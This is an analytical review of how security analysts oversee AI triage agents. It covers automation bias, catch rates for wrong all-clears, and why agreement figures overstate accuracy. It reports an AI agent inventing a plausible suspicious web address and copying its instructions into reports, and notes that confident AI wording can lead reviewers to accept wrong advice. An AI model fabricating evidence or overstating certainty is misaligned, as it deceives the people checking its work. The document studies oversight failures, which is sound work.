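The table is good evidence that these analysts did not simply accept the AI's alarms, but it contains almost none about whether they would have noticed a real attack that the AI had labelled benign.

Analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, which could mean that they checked carefully and every verdict was right, or that they barely looked and missed several wrong ones. The table doesn't show which happened, because nobody outside the original review investigated these tickets again.

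The number of wrong verdicts among the 38 benign ones is very uncertain because it depends on the share of attacks the Companion missed. If the analysts judged every uncertain and malicious finding correctly, the 24 tickets they filed as malicious were all the attacks the Companion had flagged. In that case, about one benign verdict would be wrong if the Companion missed 3.1% of attacks, the rate Tsegai and colleagues measured for their own design. About 16 would be wrong if it missed 40%, like the weaker designs they tested. Even if a fresh investigation confirmed all 38, we could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 8% of such verdicts were wrong.

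The analysts' own decisions could also have produced false closures. On 33 tickets, they filed a benign verdict after the Companion had proposed an uncertain or malicious one. A SOC that barred operators from clearing findings would have needed a colleague to decide each of these, as well as the 38 where the analyst and the AI agreed. The study has no comparison group to show how many mistakes, if any, the colleague would have found.

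The filed reports would not have helped a manager find such mistakes. On 26 tickets the analyst deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty before closing the case as benign. Someone reading the ticket later would find a confident report, often in the AI's words, and no sign that the AI had been unsure. The Companion's logs kept the original drafts, but only the research team could read them. This restriction protected the participating analysts, but it also kept the SOC from calculating a catch rate from its own records.

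### The mistakes analysts noticed

The study documents one case in which the Companion invented evidence. On a ticket about a Cloudflare tunnel, it named a specific web address as suspicious. The address had the right form for a tunnel, but it was not in the alert or in anything the Companion had looked up. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a genuine result. The analyst discovered the problem by asking the Companion where the address came from.

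Other failures were easier to see. The Companion twice called a tool incorrectly, and the tool returned an error. On five tickets it copied parts of its own instructions into the report, and the analyst deleted the copied text. On 12 tickets its searches failed to identify the device, the user or the contents of the traffic, and the analyst supplied the missing details by hand.

The invented address shows that an experienced analyst can catch a plausible falsehood, but it is very little evidence of how often analysts do so. One catch out of one is statistically consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. Both known errors, the invented address and the misplaced malware sample, made a ticket look more dangerous than it was. An analyst who expects most alerts to be false has a reason to question such claims, but the same expectation makes it harder to notice an error that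 makes an attack look harmless.

### The effect of screenshots

Analysts at this SOC normally attached screenshots from their tools to a report. The first version of the Companion presented the same results in text instead, and analysts would not rely on it even when the text was correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. In more than four weeks, they used the Companion on only three tickets.

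On 28 May the researchers added automatic screenshots of the pages behind each lookup. The model handled only text and could not have produced the images, so analysts could trust that a screenshot showed what the source had returned. Analysts then used the Companion on 105 more tickets and kept at least some of its screenshots on 95 of them. The share of the SOC's tickets that went through the Companion rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four.

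Median similarity between draft and report also rose, from 50.0% to 96.7%. The earlier group had only three tickets, so the researchers present this as a description, not a controlled comparison. Later changes to the Companion's instructions may also have encouraged use.

A screenshot can confirm that a lookup is real without confirming that it is relevant. In the case of the misplaced malware sample, the Companion looked up the sample and found that it was malicious. A screenshot of the result would have been authentic but would have supported a false conclusion about the computer. Screenshots also show only the searches that the Companion ran, so an analyst cannot use them to find a log that the Companion never opened. Failing to open a log is a likely way for an AI to miss an attack. Making evidence easier to check may still help, but this study measured its effect on adoption, not on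 errors.

### How far the study supports limited overtrust

The researchers conclude that their observations seem to ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. Analysts were suspicious until they could see the evidence, changed verdicts and recommendations they disagreed with, and noticed some mistakes. They also added their own screenshots to 51 tickets, which suggests that they looked beyond the draft many times.

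Other details are harder to interpret. On 91 tickets, the analyst sent the Companion no message after the opening request, and may have read the draft closely or only glanced at it. The two most frequent users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, including any interruptions. Before they had the Companion, one had estimated 10 to 20 minutes per ticket and the other about 15. The time saved could have come from the routine lookups, from less thinking, or from both. One of the two said that it let them analyse tickets in more depth, and later told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

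The conditions of the study favoured careful review. Managers had picked analysts they expected to spot errors, and the analysts could avoid tickets that seemed unsuitable for the AI. They knew that the Companion was experimental and that they were responsible for the result. Its developers worked beside them and could answer questions. The researchers expect such conditions to encourage caution, and they say that trust might change if a SOC formally adopted the system. A new analyst whose employer has approved the AI and who has to use it on every alert might behave differently.

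The researchers also acknowledge that their analysts could not independently judge the AI's accuracy, because they had read its reasoning before deciding. They suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. Without that check, the evidence supports the conclusion that these analysts readily overruled warnings they considered excessive, but not that overtrust was limited in general, because whether they trusted the AI's all-clears too much is unknown.

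### Other workplaces

A larger record of analysts' use of AI comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations for attacks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to the language model GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% were about computer commands, typically what a command did, and 22% were requests for help with writing. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Of the 950 queries about commands, 3% were requests for a verdict, and these came from just seven analysts.

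Singh and colleagues infer that most analysts wanted evidence and context but preferred to decide for themselves. That may be true, but the set-up also discouraged requests for verdicts. The model had no access to the company's systems or the internet, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it could explain a command but not check whether an administrator had a good reason to run it. An agent that can search the logs is better able to propose a verdict, and the Companion did so without being asked.

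An analyst can also receive a judgement without asking for one. When analysts asked about a command, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour, inferred the command's purpose and described the risks. An implied verdict might therefore have influenced someone who asked only for an explanation. The researchers classified the analysts' questions but did not systematically classify the answers, so the 4% does not measure how often the AI affected a decision.

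The study did not measure whether the answers were right either, but it contains a few signs that analysts noticed errors. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it despite apparent mistakes. In *AI cybersecurity study*, CSIRO, the Australian science agency whose researchers worked on the project, describes plans for a follow-up that would use two years of data and compare analysts' experiences with the logs.

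In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) observed trust growing much as it had at the university. Two doctoral students spent six months in the SOC of a multinational company and developed AI tools with the staff, who moved from scepticism to sustained use. This extends the evidence to a commercial workplace, but the study is only partly independent of the university one because the research teams overlap and used the same approach. Sustained use also does not establish that decisions improved. Hahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysts made little use of a deployed tool that explained its AI's output, and their accuracy did not improve.

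Interviews suggest that analysts may check AI output less as they get used to it. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, the 25 practitioners rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks, mainly because it could make them miss an attack. A few admitted that they did not always verify the AI's output. Participants blamed time pressure, fatigue and habit, among other things, and said that a well-written explanation can be convincing even when it is wrong. One SOC manager predicted that people would skip a review once because the tool had been working well, then skip it again until the AI was making decisions without anyone noticing.

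More participants probably skipped checks than the few who admitted it, since people tend to overstate how carefully they check. The interviews cannot show how many attacks anyone missed as a result. Some participants thought that only experts could reliably spot the AI's errors, which helps explain why the university's managers chose experienced analysts. This view is a concern for SOCs that hope to use AI mainly to support junior staff.

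Most participants also wanted AI to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. The Companion's many uncertain verdicts had roughly this effect, and analysts closed 65% of them as benign. An AI that leans towards alarms wrongly closes fewer real threats, but analysts then regularly dismiss its warnings, and after seeing many harmless tunnels they may dismiss a dangerous one just as quickly.

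Some analysts may dislike sharing decisions with an AI. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The respondents preferred work to be either entirely human or fully automated, with little interest in a mix. Reviewing an AI's proposed verdict is a mix, so analysts may resist it when a SOC introduces it. But a stated preference does not predict what analysts will do with a particular finding. The university analysts began reviewing AI verdicts once the tool fitted their routine.

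In an earlier paper, *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) proposed safeguards against automation bias in SOCs, including appraising how the automation performs and training analysts in how it works. They offered these as factors for successful adoption and did not test them on analysts at work.

### Agreement and accuracy

A company selling an AI system may report how often its customers' analysts agree with the AI's verdicts. The figure is easy to collect because the software already records the verdicts of both the AI and the analysts. But it measures the AI's accuracy only if the analysts are right, and it measures nothing about the AI if they accept whatever it proposes.

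The problem is clearest when attacks are rare. Suppose one alert in 100 is a real attack and an AI labels every alert benign. Perfect reviewers would correct the AI on every attack, so they would agree with it 99% of the time. Reviewers who accepted every label would miss every attack, but they would give the vendor a better figure because they would agree with the AI 100% of the time.

The same effect appears at other levels of accuracy. Let *a* be the share of the AI's verdicts that are right and *c* the catch rate. To keep the sums simple, assume that reviewers never overturn a right verdict. Then

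agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

share of recorded verdicts that are right = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*

| AI verdicts that are right | Catch rate | Agreement | Recorded verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 96% | 84% |
| 80% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

A 96% agreement rate could therefore come from an accurate AI with excellent reviewers, or from a much weaker AI whose reviewers miss four-fifths of its mistakes. In the last row, agreement is 100% because the reviewers catch none of the AI's mistakes.

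The way a product collects verdicts can raise the agreement figure further. Some agents, such as Microsoft's, record a verdict before the analyst does. If a vendor counted every unchanged verdict as agreement, it would include alerts that no one had opened.

A low agreement rate can also make an AI look less accurate than it is. At the university, analysts and the Companion agreed on 67% of tickets. On 29 of the 36 tickets where they differed, one side had filed an uncertain verdict. On the remaining seven, the researchers found only one clear AI error. Sometimes the analyst knew something the AI could not look up, and sometimes the two used "malicious" to mean different things.

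Comparing analysts' verdicts with the AI's is more informative if the analysts record theirs before they see the AI's, because they then can't agree simply by accepting its answer. They may still make the same mistake as the AI, for instance if both rely on logs that do not cover the attacker's activity.

Many SOCs have no better figure of their own to compare with a vendor's. In Crowley's survey, the most commonly reported measure was the number of incidents handled, used by 70% of respondents. It has been the most common measure for ten years, although it does not show whether the SOC caught the right threats. To measure accuracy, a SOC needs an answer that does not depend on the original review. It can have someone investigate a sample of closed alerts again from scratch, or use test cases with known answers.

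## Experiments on whether people catch wrong AI advice

Experiments can measure how often people accept a wrong all-clear, because researchers choose cases with known answers and can give wrong advice on purpose. The field study at the University of South Florida could not measure this because nobody knew which all-clears were wrong. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the experiment that most closely matches a SOC, a trial of Microsoft's phishing agent. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the phishing emails that it had wrongly called harmless, while analysts without the agent missed 17%.

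### Automation bias, complacency and rare targets

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from an automated aid (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). An error of omission is failing to act because the aid gave no warning. Suppose the AI reports that the São Paulo login came through the company VPN, but the address belongs to a hotel. An analyst who accepts the report and clears the alert makes an error of commission. Suppose the intruder has also set the mailbox to forward email to an outside address, and the AI never checked for that. An analyst who reads only the AI's finding will miss the forwarding, which is an error of omission.

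Complacency is a related habit, in which people watch a system less closely because they rely on it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. An analyst with forty open tickets can't check everything closely, and can easily neglect to check an AI that has been right all week.

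Even without any advice, people searching for something are more likely to overlook it if it seldom appears. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) cites a study by Sawyer and Hancock in which people got worse at detecting malicious emails as the share of such emails fell.

Reviewing a queue of AI all-clears encourages all of these errors at once. If one alert in 100 is a real attack and the AI misses 3% of attacks, about one all-clear in 3,300 is wrong. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each will work for about 275 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks, between wrong all-clears. All that time her quick approvals are correct, so she learns to trust the AI and check less. The AI's finding directs her to the logs it searched and gives her no reason to open the others. If she approves a wrong all-clear, she may never find out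 that she missed an attack.

A more accurate AI can lower the catch rate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If *m* is the share of attacks that the AI clears and *c* is the reviewers' catch rate on those, the share of attacks that stay closed is

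*m*(1 − *c*)

If an AI misses 4% of attacks and reviewers catch 60% of those misses, 1.6% of attacks go undetected. If a new model halves the miss rate to 2% but the reviewers' catch rate falls to 20%, 1.6% still go undetected.

### Phishing emails with planted errors

Bono, who works at Microsoft, recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A comparison group of 52 analysts worked without AI. Another 56 saw the AI agent's verdict on each email and could open its explanation. The remaining 59 received the emails in the order the agent had chosen, without knowing that an AI was involved.

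The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict on certain emails and attaching a plausible explanation from a similar message. A phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365, for example, came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each queue contained one phishing email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 95% of the "harmless" verdicts and 80% of the "malicious" ones were correct, which matched their queues.

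When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict agreed with it. In the comparison group, 48% also judged those emails malicious, and the difference could be due to chance. This supports Bono's conclusion that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. They deferred much more to harmless verdicts, which let an attack through when they are wrong.

The agent called 20 emails harmless, and 19 of them were. The figures for these emails show what the analysts gained and lost by seeing the agent's verdicts. The first row gives the result of accepting every verdict without checking it.

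| | Phishing email caught | Harmless emails wrongly called malicious | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Analysts who saw the verdict | 54% | 14% | 84% |
| Analysts without AI | 83% | 35% | 66% |

Most of the change was in how ready analysts were to call an email malicious. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell two kinds of case apart as

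*d*′ = *z*(share of real threats caught) − *z*(share of harmless cases wrongly flagged)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. From the group averages, *d*′ is about 1.3 without the AI and 1.2 with it. The analysts could distinguish phishing from ordinary email almost as well as before, but they needed stronger evidence to contradict a harmless verdict.

Some of that caution was reasonable, since the analysts knew that the verdict was usually right. The pay scheme also encouraged it. Analysts earned four points for identifying a phishing email, one for identifying a harmless email, and more money for speed. On these 20 emails, accepting every verdict without checking it would have earned 19 points. The analysts who saw the verdicts averaged about 18.5, and those without AI 15.7. Working without the AI is better only if a missed phishing email does more than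 about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The order of the emails may explain part of the gap. Analysts with the AI first saw the five emails it called malicious, so the phishing email it wrongly cleared came among 19 harmless ones. That rarity alone could have made it harder to notice. The comparison group saw all the emails in random order, with phishing making up a fifth of the queue throughout. The third group had the same order as the AI group without the verdicts, so it could help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. However, Bono's comparison of responses to wrong verdicts leaves it out. Each analyst also judged only one wrong all-clear, so the 29-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 17 points either way.

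These results transfer to a SOC better than any others here, because professional analysts judged real reports with a product that companies use. Like independent reviewers under the operator rule, the analysts had not run the agent, yet they missed nearly half of the wrong all-clears. A SOC's reviewers would know their own organisation better, but they would also see wrong all-clears far less often than once in 20. Bono takes the analysts' deference as a reason to let the agent close these emails by itself, but it could equally be a reason to have analysts decide before they see the verdict.

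### Confident wrong answers

The wording of an AI's answer affects how readily people accept it. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* with people who were not professional analysts. In one experiment, 34 people each judged six emails, three alone and three with help from Llama 2, a small language model. In the other, 24 cybersecurity students and researchers each judged four samples of network traffic, two alone and then two with GPT-4. The AI's answers on emails were wrong 9% of the time and inconclusive 12% of the time. On network traffic, they were wrong 13% of the time and inconclusive 31% of the time.

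People did better overall with the AI. They identified 75% of intrusions with it, up from 59% without it, although practice may explain some of this gain because everyone worked alone first. They identified 94% of phishing emails with the AI, up from 91%. Across both experiments, people corrected a wrong answer after good advice 28 times, ignored good advice 14 times, and abandoned a right answer for a wrong one 8 times.

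About half of the AI's answers on emails were definite, such as "This is a phishing email". Definite wording multiplied the odds that people followed the advice by about 4.8 (*e*^1.57, where 1.57 is the reported regression coefficient). Tariq and colleagues found that confident answers improved people's decisions when the AI was right and added to their errors when it was wrong.

An AI's wording can also lead people to question its answer. One participant suspected an intrusion, but the AI called the traffic normal while pointing out some semi-suspicious values. The participant noticed the conflict and kept their original judgement. In a SOC, an operator who tidies the AI's report before passing it on may remove wording that would have led a reviewer to question it.

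The results do not provide a catch rate because Tariq and colleagues do not report how often people started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. In the network experiment, 13% of 48 sessions is about six wrong answers, so the five abandoned judgements are worrying but come from a very small sample. The findings apply most directly to trainees and to models much weaker than those now available.

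*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) also reports that people accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones. The participants, not all of them professional analysts, triaged simulated alerts with an AI that was sometimes misleading. Some came to accept its advice with little scrutiny and decided faster. Others became sceptical after an early mistake and kept overriding the AI even when it was right.

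Both patterns are plausible, but the paper gives no number of participants, AI error rate or effect sizes to support them. It also says that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet it compares people who met misleading advice early with people who did not. Until someone repeats the experiment and reports full figures, a SOC can treat the findings as a reason to watch how analysts respond to a new tool's first mistakes, but not as a prediction of what they will do.

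### Explanations, false alarms and speed

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation. Their accuracy was 65% with a display of the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written reason, 78% with an explanation of what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence display they could expand to read the reason.

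A difference of 17 points is large, but Rajhans does not report how often the AI was wrong or how people performed when it was. If the AI was right on 80% of the alerts, someone who followed it every time would score 80%. The better explanations may have helped people catch mistakes, or only persuaded them to follow good advice. The accuracy figures also combine missed threats with false alarms, so they do not show how many attacks people overlooked. Rajhans observed that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, which is a concern for SOCs whose AI writes fluent reports for junior staff.

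Layman and Roden tested the effect of making real alerts rarer, without AI advice. They asked students and other volunteers at a university to judge 50 simulated impossible-travel alerts, like the one about Leeds and São Paulo. Half of the alerts were false for 25 people, and 86% were false for the other 26. The median participant caught 83% of the real alerts in the first group and 86% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

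This result is weak evidence that rarity does no harm. The second group had only seven real alerts, so one miss changed a person's score by 14 points, and its average catch rate was lower, at 69% compared with 78%. Real alerts also made up one in seven of the total, a far higher share than in most SOC queues. The decline that Sawyer and Hancock observed occurred when only 1% of emails were malicious.

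More false alarms made people slower and less precise. The median time rose from 13 to 19 minutes, and the median share of escalated alerts that were real fell from 80% to 33%. One participant reported escalating doubtful alerts to avoid missing a threat. An AI verdict of "benign" could weaken this useful caution, as such verdicts did in Bono's trial.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes another trial, in which 148 security professionals investigated two simulated incidents, some by hand and some with a product from Dropzone AI. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* states that the company commissioned the study, while IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company did not influence the findings. Accuracy was 97% with the product and 68% without it in one incident, and 85% and 63% in the other. People with the product also finished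 45% and 61% faster.

Those gains may be real, but they do not show whether people catch the AI's mistakes. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the study focused on escalated alerts where a person has to validate a malicious finding. Dropzone AI's account gives no error rate for the product and no results for cases where its advice was wrong. A useful follow-up to the trial would have similar analysts review malicious alerts that the AI had marked as benign.

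### West Point cadets and the public

Military researchers have tested wrong advice more directly. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made about half the recommendations wrong.

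In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough to identify the aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%. Both estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI.

These rates probably understate how easily people gave up a right answer. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516 easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice, close to the total of about 524 (236 × 5 × 4/9) that the design would produce if they counted every such round. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds where the wrong advice matched the cadet's own first answer, so the cadet had no right answer to give up.

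The cadets' advantage may also come partly from being better at the task. They scored 77% during practice, while the public scored 52%, about what guessing would achieve. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. After adjusting for practice scores, the researchers still found that cadets did better, but acknowledge they cannot prove that military training was the cause.

Cadets paid more attention than the public to the quality of the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers said it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they said it was still in testing. This difference hardly affected the public. A SOC might get a similar benefit by telling reviewers how an AI has performed on each type of alert.

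The percentages do not carry over to a SOC. Identifying an aircraft takes seconds, whereas checking an all-clear can mean searching several logs. An AI that is wrong half the time also gives people constant practice at disagreeing with it. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it does not show how often people miss attacks that a finding omits.

### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors examine evidence in their own field and a missed disease can do as much harm as a missed attack. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists,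 from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

Experience helped a great deal, but the best group still got more than half of these cases wrong. Radiologists choose from several closely related categories, so a suggestion may influence them more easily than it would an analyst with clear evidence of an attack. The early run of correct advice resembles conditions in a SOC, where reviewers see many correct all-clears before the first wrong one.

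Evidence can mislead reviewers as well as help them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. The AI was wrong on about one question in eight. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

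In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The comparison was not randomised, so physicians whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favourably. Still, a SOC faces the same danger when a finding cites a genuine log entry that does not prove its conclusion, as with the misplaced malware sample at the university.

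A randomised trial with pathologists gives a more reassuring result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), each pathologist worked with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and its errors caused harm, by the study's strict definition, in 12 of those 120 (10%). Pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 90%, because they may have got some of those cases wrong without the AI too. The AI's low error rate makes this trial more realistic than most, but the pathologists could see the whole specimen image, while a security analyst may not know which log contains the missing evidence.

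Showing an AI's reasoning does not ensure that people catch its wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to test whether a person and an AI together outperform either alone, as many organisations assume. Combinations often fell short on decision-making tasks and showed more promise on creative ones, according to MIT Sloan (2024). Clark (2024), in a summary with the same title, adds that where people alone did worse than the AI, giving them the final decision made the results worse.

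Later trials with doctors fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, published in 2026, in which doctors diagnosed cases more accurately with an AI, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In earlier trials by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses. It did improve their decisions about patient care, but doctors using it took longer.

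Overall accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether a SOC should keep the reviewer. On the emails that Microsoft's agent classified as harmless, the agent alone was more accurate than the analysts who saw its verdicts, but those analysts caught more than half of the phishing emails it had missed. The meta-analysis is a good reason to doubt that a reviewer will improve every kind of decision, but a much weaker reason to stop looking for false closures.

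### The dispute over expertise

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that many experiments exaggerate automation bias because they test the wrong people for the task. Of the studies that found this bias, five tested paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested experts on unfamiliar work. Three tested experts on tasks from their own jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on their own work.

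The argument is a good one because online workers who earn money by finishing quickly have little reason to check an AI. However, it rests on few studies, and the review's total of nine studies that found bias doesn't match its groups, which add up to ten. Experts in these studies also differed from other participants in motivation and task difficulty, so something other than expertise may have protected them.

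The experiments that report responses to wrong advice do not rank neatly by expertise.

| Source | People | Share of advice that was wrong | Result when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | Security analysts | 1 in 20 harmless verdicts | 54% caught the phishing email |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Radiologists | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | 20% to 46% correct, rising with experience |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology physicians | About 1 in 8 answers | 65% kept an answer that had been right |
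| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | About half | About 92% did not follow it |
| Kahn and colleagues | Members of the public | About half | About 82% did not follow it |

Members of the public who could barely identify an aircraft resisted wrong AI advice more often than experienced radiologists reading mammograms, although the percentages measure slightly different things. Expertise alone does not easily explain this pattern. The members of the public had seen the AI fail repeatedly, while the radiologists had first seen it succeed ten times in a row.

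Within a single profession, experience usually helps people catch wrong AI advice, as it did for the radiologists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees in medicine agreed with wrong AI advice more often than their colleagues, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check. This is a problem for reviewers of all-clears, because confirming that nothing happened usually takes more searching than confirming one suspicious event.

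The most useful experience may be recent work on similar alerts and familiarity with the particular network. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year in the job detected 8 to 9 percentage points more phishing emails than others, probably because junior staff spend more time on reported emails. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which knowledge of the particular network improved decisions more than general security expertise did. A senior manager, or an outside reviewer hired by a small team, could therefore be worse at catching some mistakes than a junior analyst who handles similar alerts every day.

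The timing of the advice may matter as much as who receives it. The cadets, the public and the physicians all gave an answer before they saw the AI's, and they resisted wrong advice more often than the radiologists and security analysts, who could see its verdict as they worked. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely on an AI more if they see its recommendation before forming their own view. A SOC that puts the AI's verdict at the top of every ticket may lose much of the benefit of an experienced reviewer.

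## Measuring and improving what reviewers catch

In the experiments that gave people wrong AI advice, the share who resisted it ranged from 20% to about 92%. A SOC cannot use any of those figures to estimate its own catch rate. It has to measure how many of the AI's wrong all-clears its reviewers correct, and then test whether a new procedure raises that number.

### False closures that remain after review

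Let *N* be the number of alerts, *p* the share that are attacks, *m* the share of attacks that the AI calls benign, and *c* the catch rate on those. The number of false closures left after review is

*N* × *p* × *m* × (1 − *c*)

A hypothetical SOC receives 100,000 alerts in a year, of which 200 are attacks. Its AI calls 10 of the attacks benign, so *m* is 5%. Reviewers with a 60% catch rate correct six of these mistakes and leave four, while reviewers with a 10% catch rate correct one and leave nine. To reduce the missed attacks to four with the weaker reviewers, the SOC would need an AI that missed only 2.2% of attacks.

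If the AI also calls 95% of the 99,800 harmless alerts benign, those 10 mistakes are among 94,820 benign verdicts, or about one in 9,500. Reviewing them all at two minutes each takes about 3,160 hours, or a year and a half of 40-hour weeks. That is roughly 530 hours for each attack found at the 60% catch rate, and 3,160 hours at the 10% rate. Two minutes is enough to read a finding but seldom enough to search the logs again, so a SOC that budgets two minutes should not assume it will get the higher rate.

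The formula covers only the AI's wrong all-clears. Reviewers can also dismiss correct warnings, and this AI raised 190 of them. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 2% of these, they add about four false closures, as many as the better reviewers missed among the all-clears. A SOC therefore needs to measure both kinds of mistake.

### Two reviewers with one summary

Adding a second reviewer can raise the catch rate. If each reviewer misses 40% of wrong all-clears and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 16%, and the four remaining false closures fall to fewer than two. The reduction will be smaller if the second reviewer is more likely than usual to miss the cases that the first one missed.

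Two people who read the same AI summary do not meet that condition. Suppose half of the wrong findings mention the detail that gives the attack away, such as a new forwarding rule on the mailbox, and half omit it. Each reviewer catches 90% of the attacks when the summary includes the detail and 30% when it does not, which still averages 60%. Both reviewers miss 1% of the attacks with the detail and 49% of those without it, or 25% overall. For reviewers of equal skill who do not confer, the general formula is

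share that both miss = (1 − *c*)² + *v*

where *v* is the variance in the chance of a miss from one case to another. In this example it is 0.16 + 0.09. If some cases fool everyone and the rest fool nobody, *v* rises to 0.24, both reviewers miss the same 40%, and the second one adds nothing.

The same problem affects the operator rule, since the operator and the reviewer usually start from the same finding. It also affects the AI and the reviewer as a pair. The attacks an AI misses probably left fewer traces than average, so a reviewer who finds 80% of all attacks unaided would find a smaller share of these missed attacks.

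Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a simulated flight. The study appeared in *Automation*, a report to NASA, and later in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). An automated aid announced when to respond to gauges and map positions, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number.

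The members of each pair watched the same screen and used the same aid, so they were not independent reviewers. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to work through. Two analysts discussing the same AI finding are in a similar position, unlike a colleague who investigates the alert separately. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Skitka mentions a companion study in which professional pilots in two-person crews also showed automation bias, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

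Hospitals have used second checks for much longer, often requiring two nurses to verify a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an early study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The rate was 29% lower with two nurses, but the researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence to link double-checking with lower error rates. Most of the studies it compared had not established whether the nurses checked independently.

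Such comparisons are also weak when errors are rare. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that let one nurse check drugs that had previously needed two. The hospital recorded four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. With counts that low, the risk could have doubled undetected.

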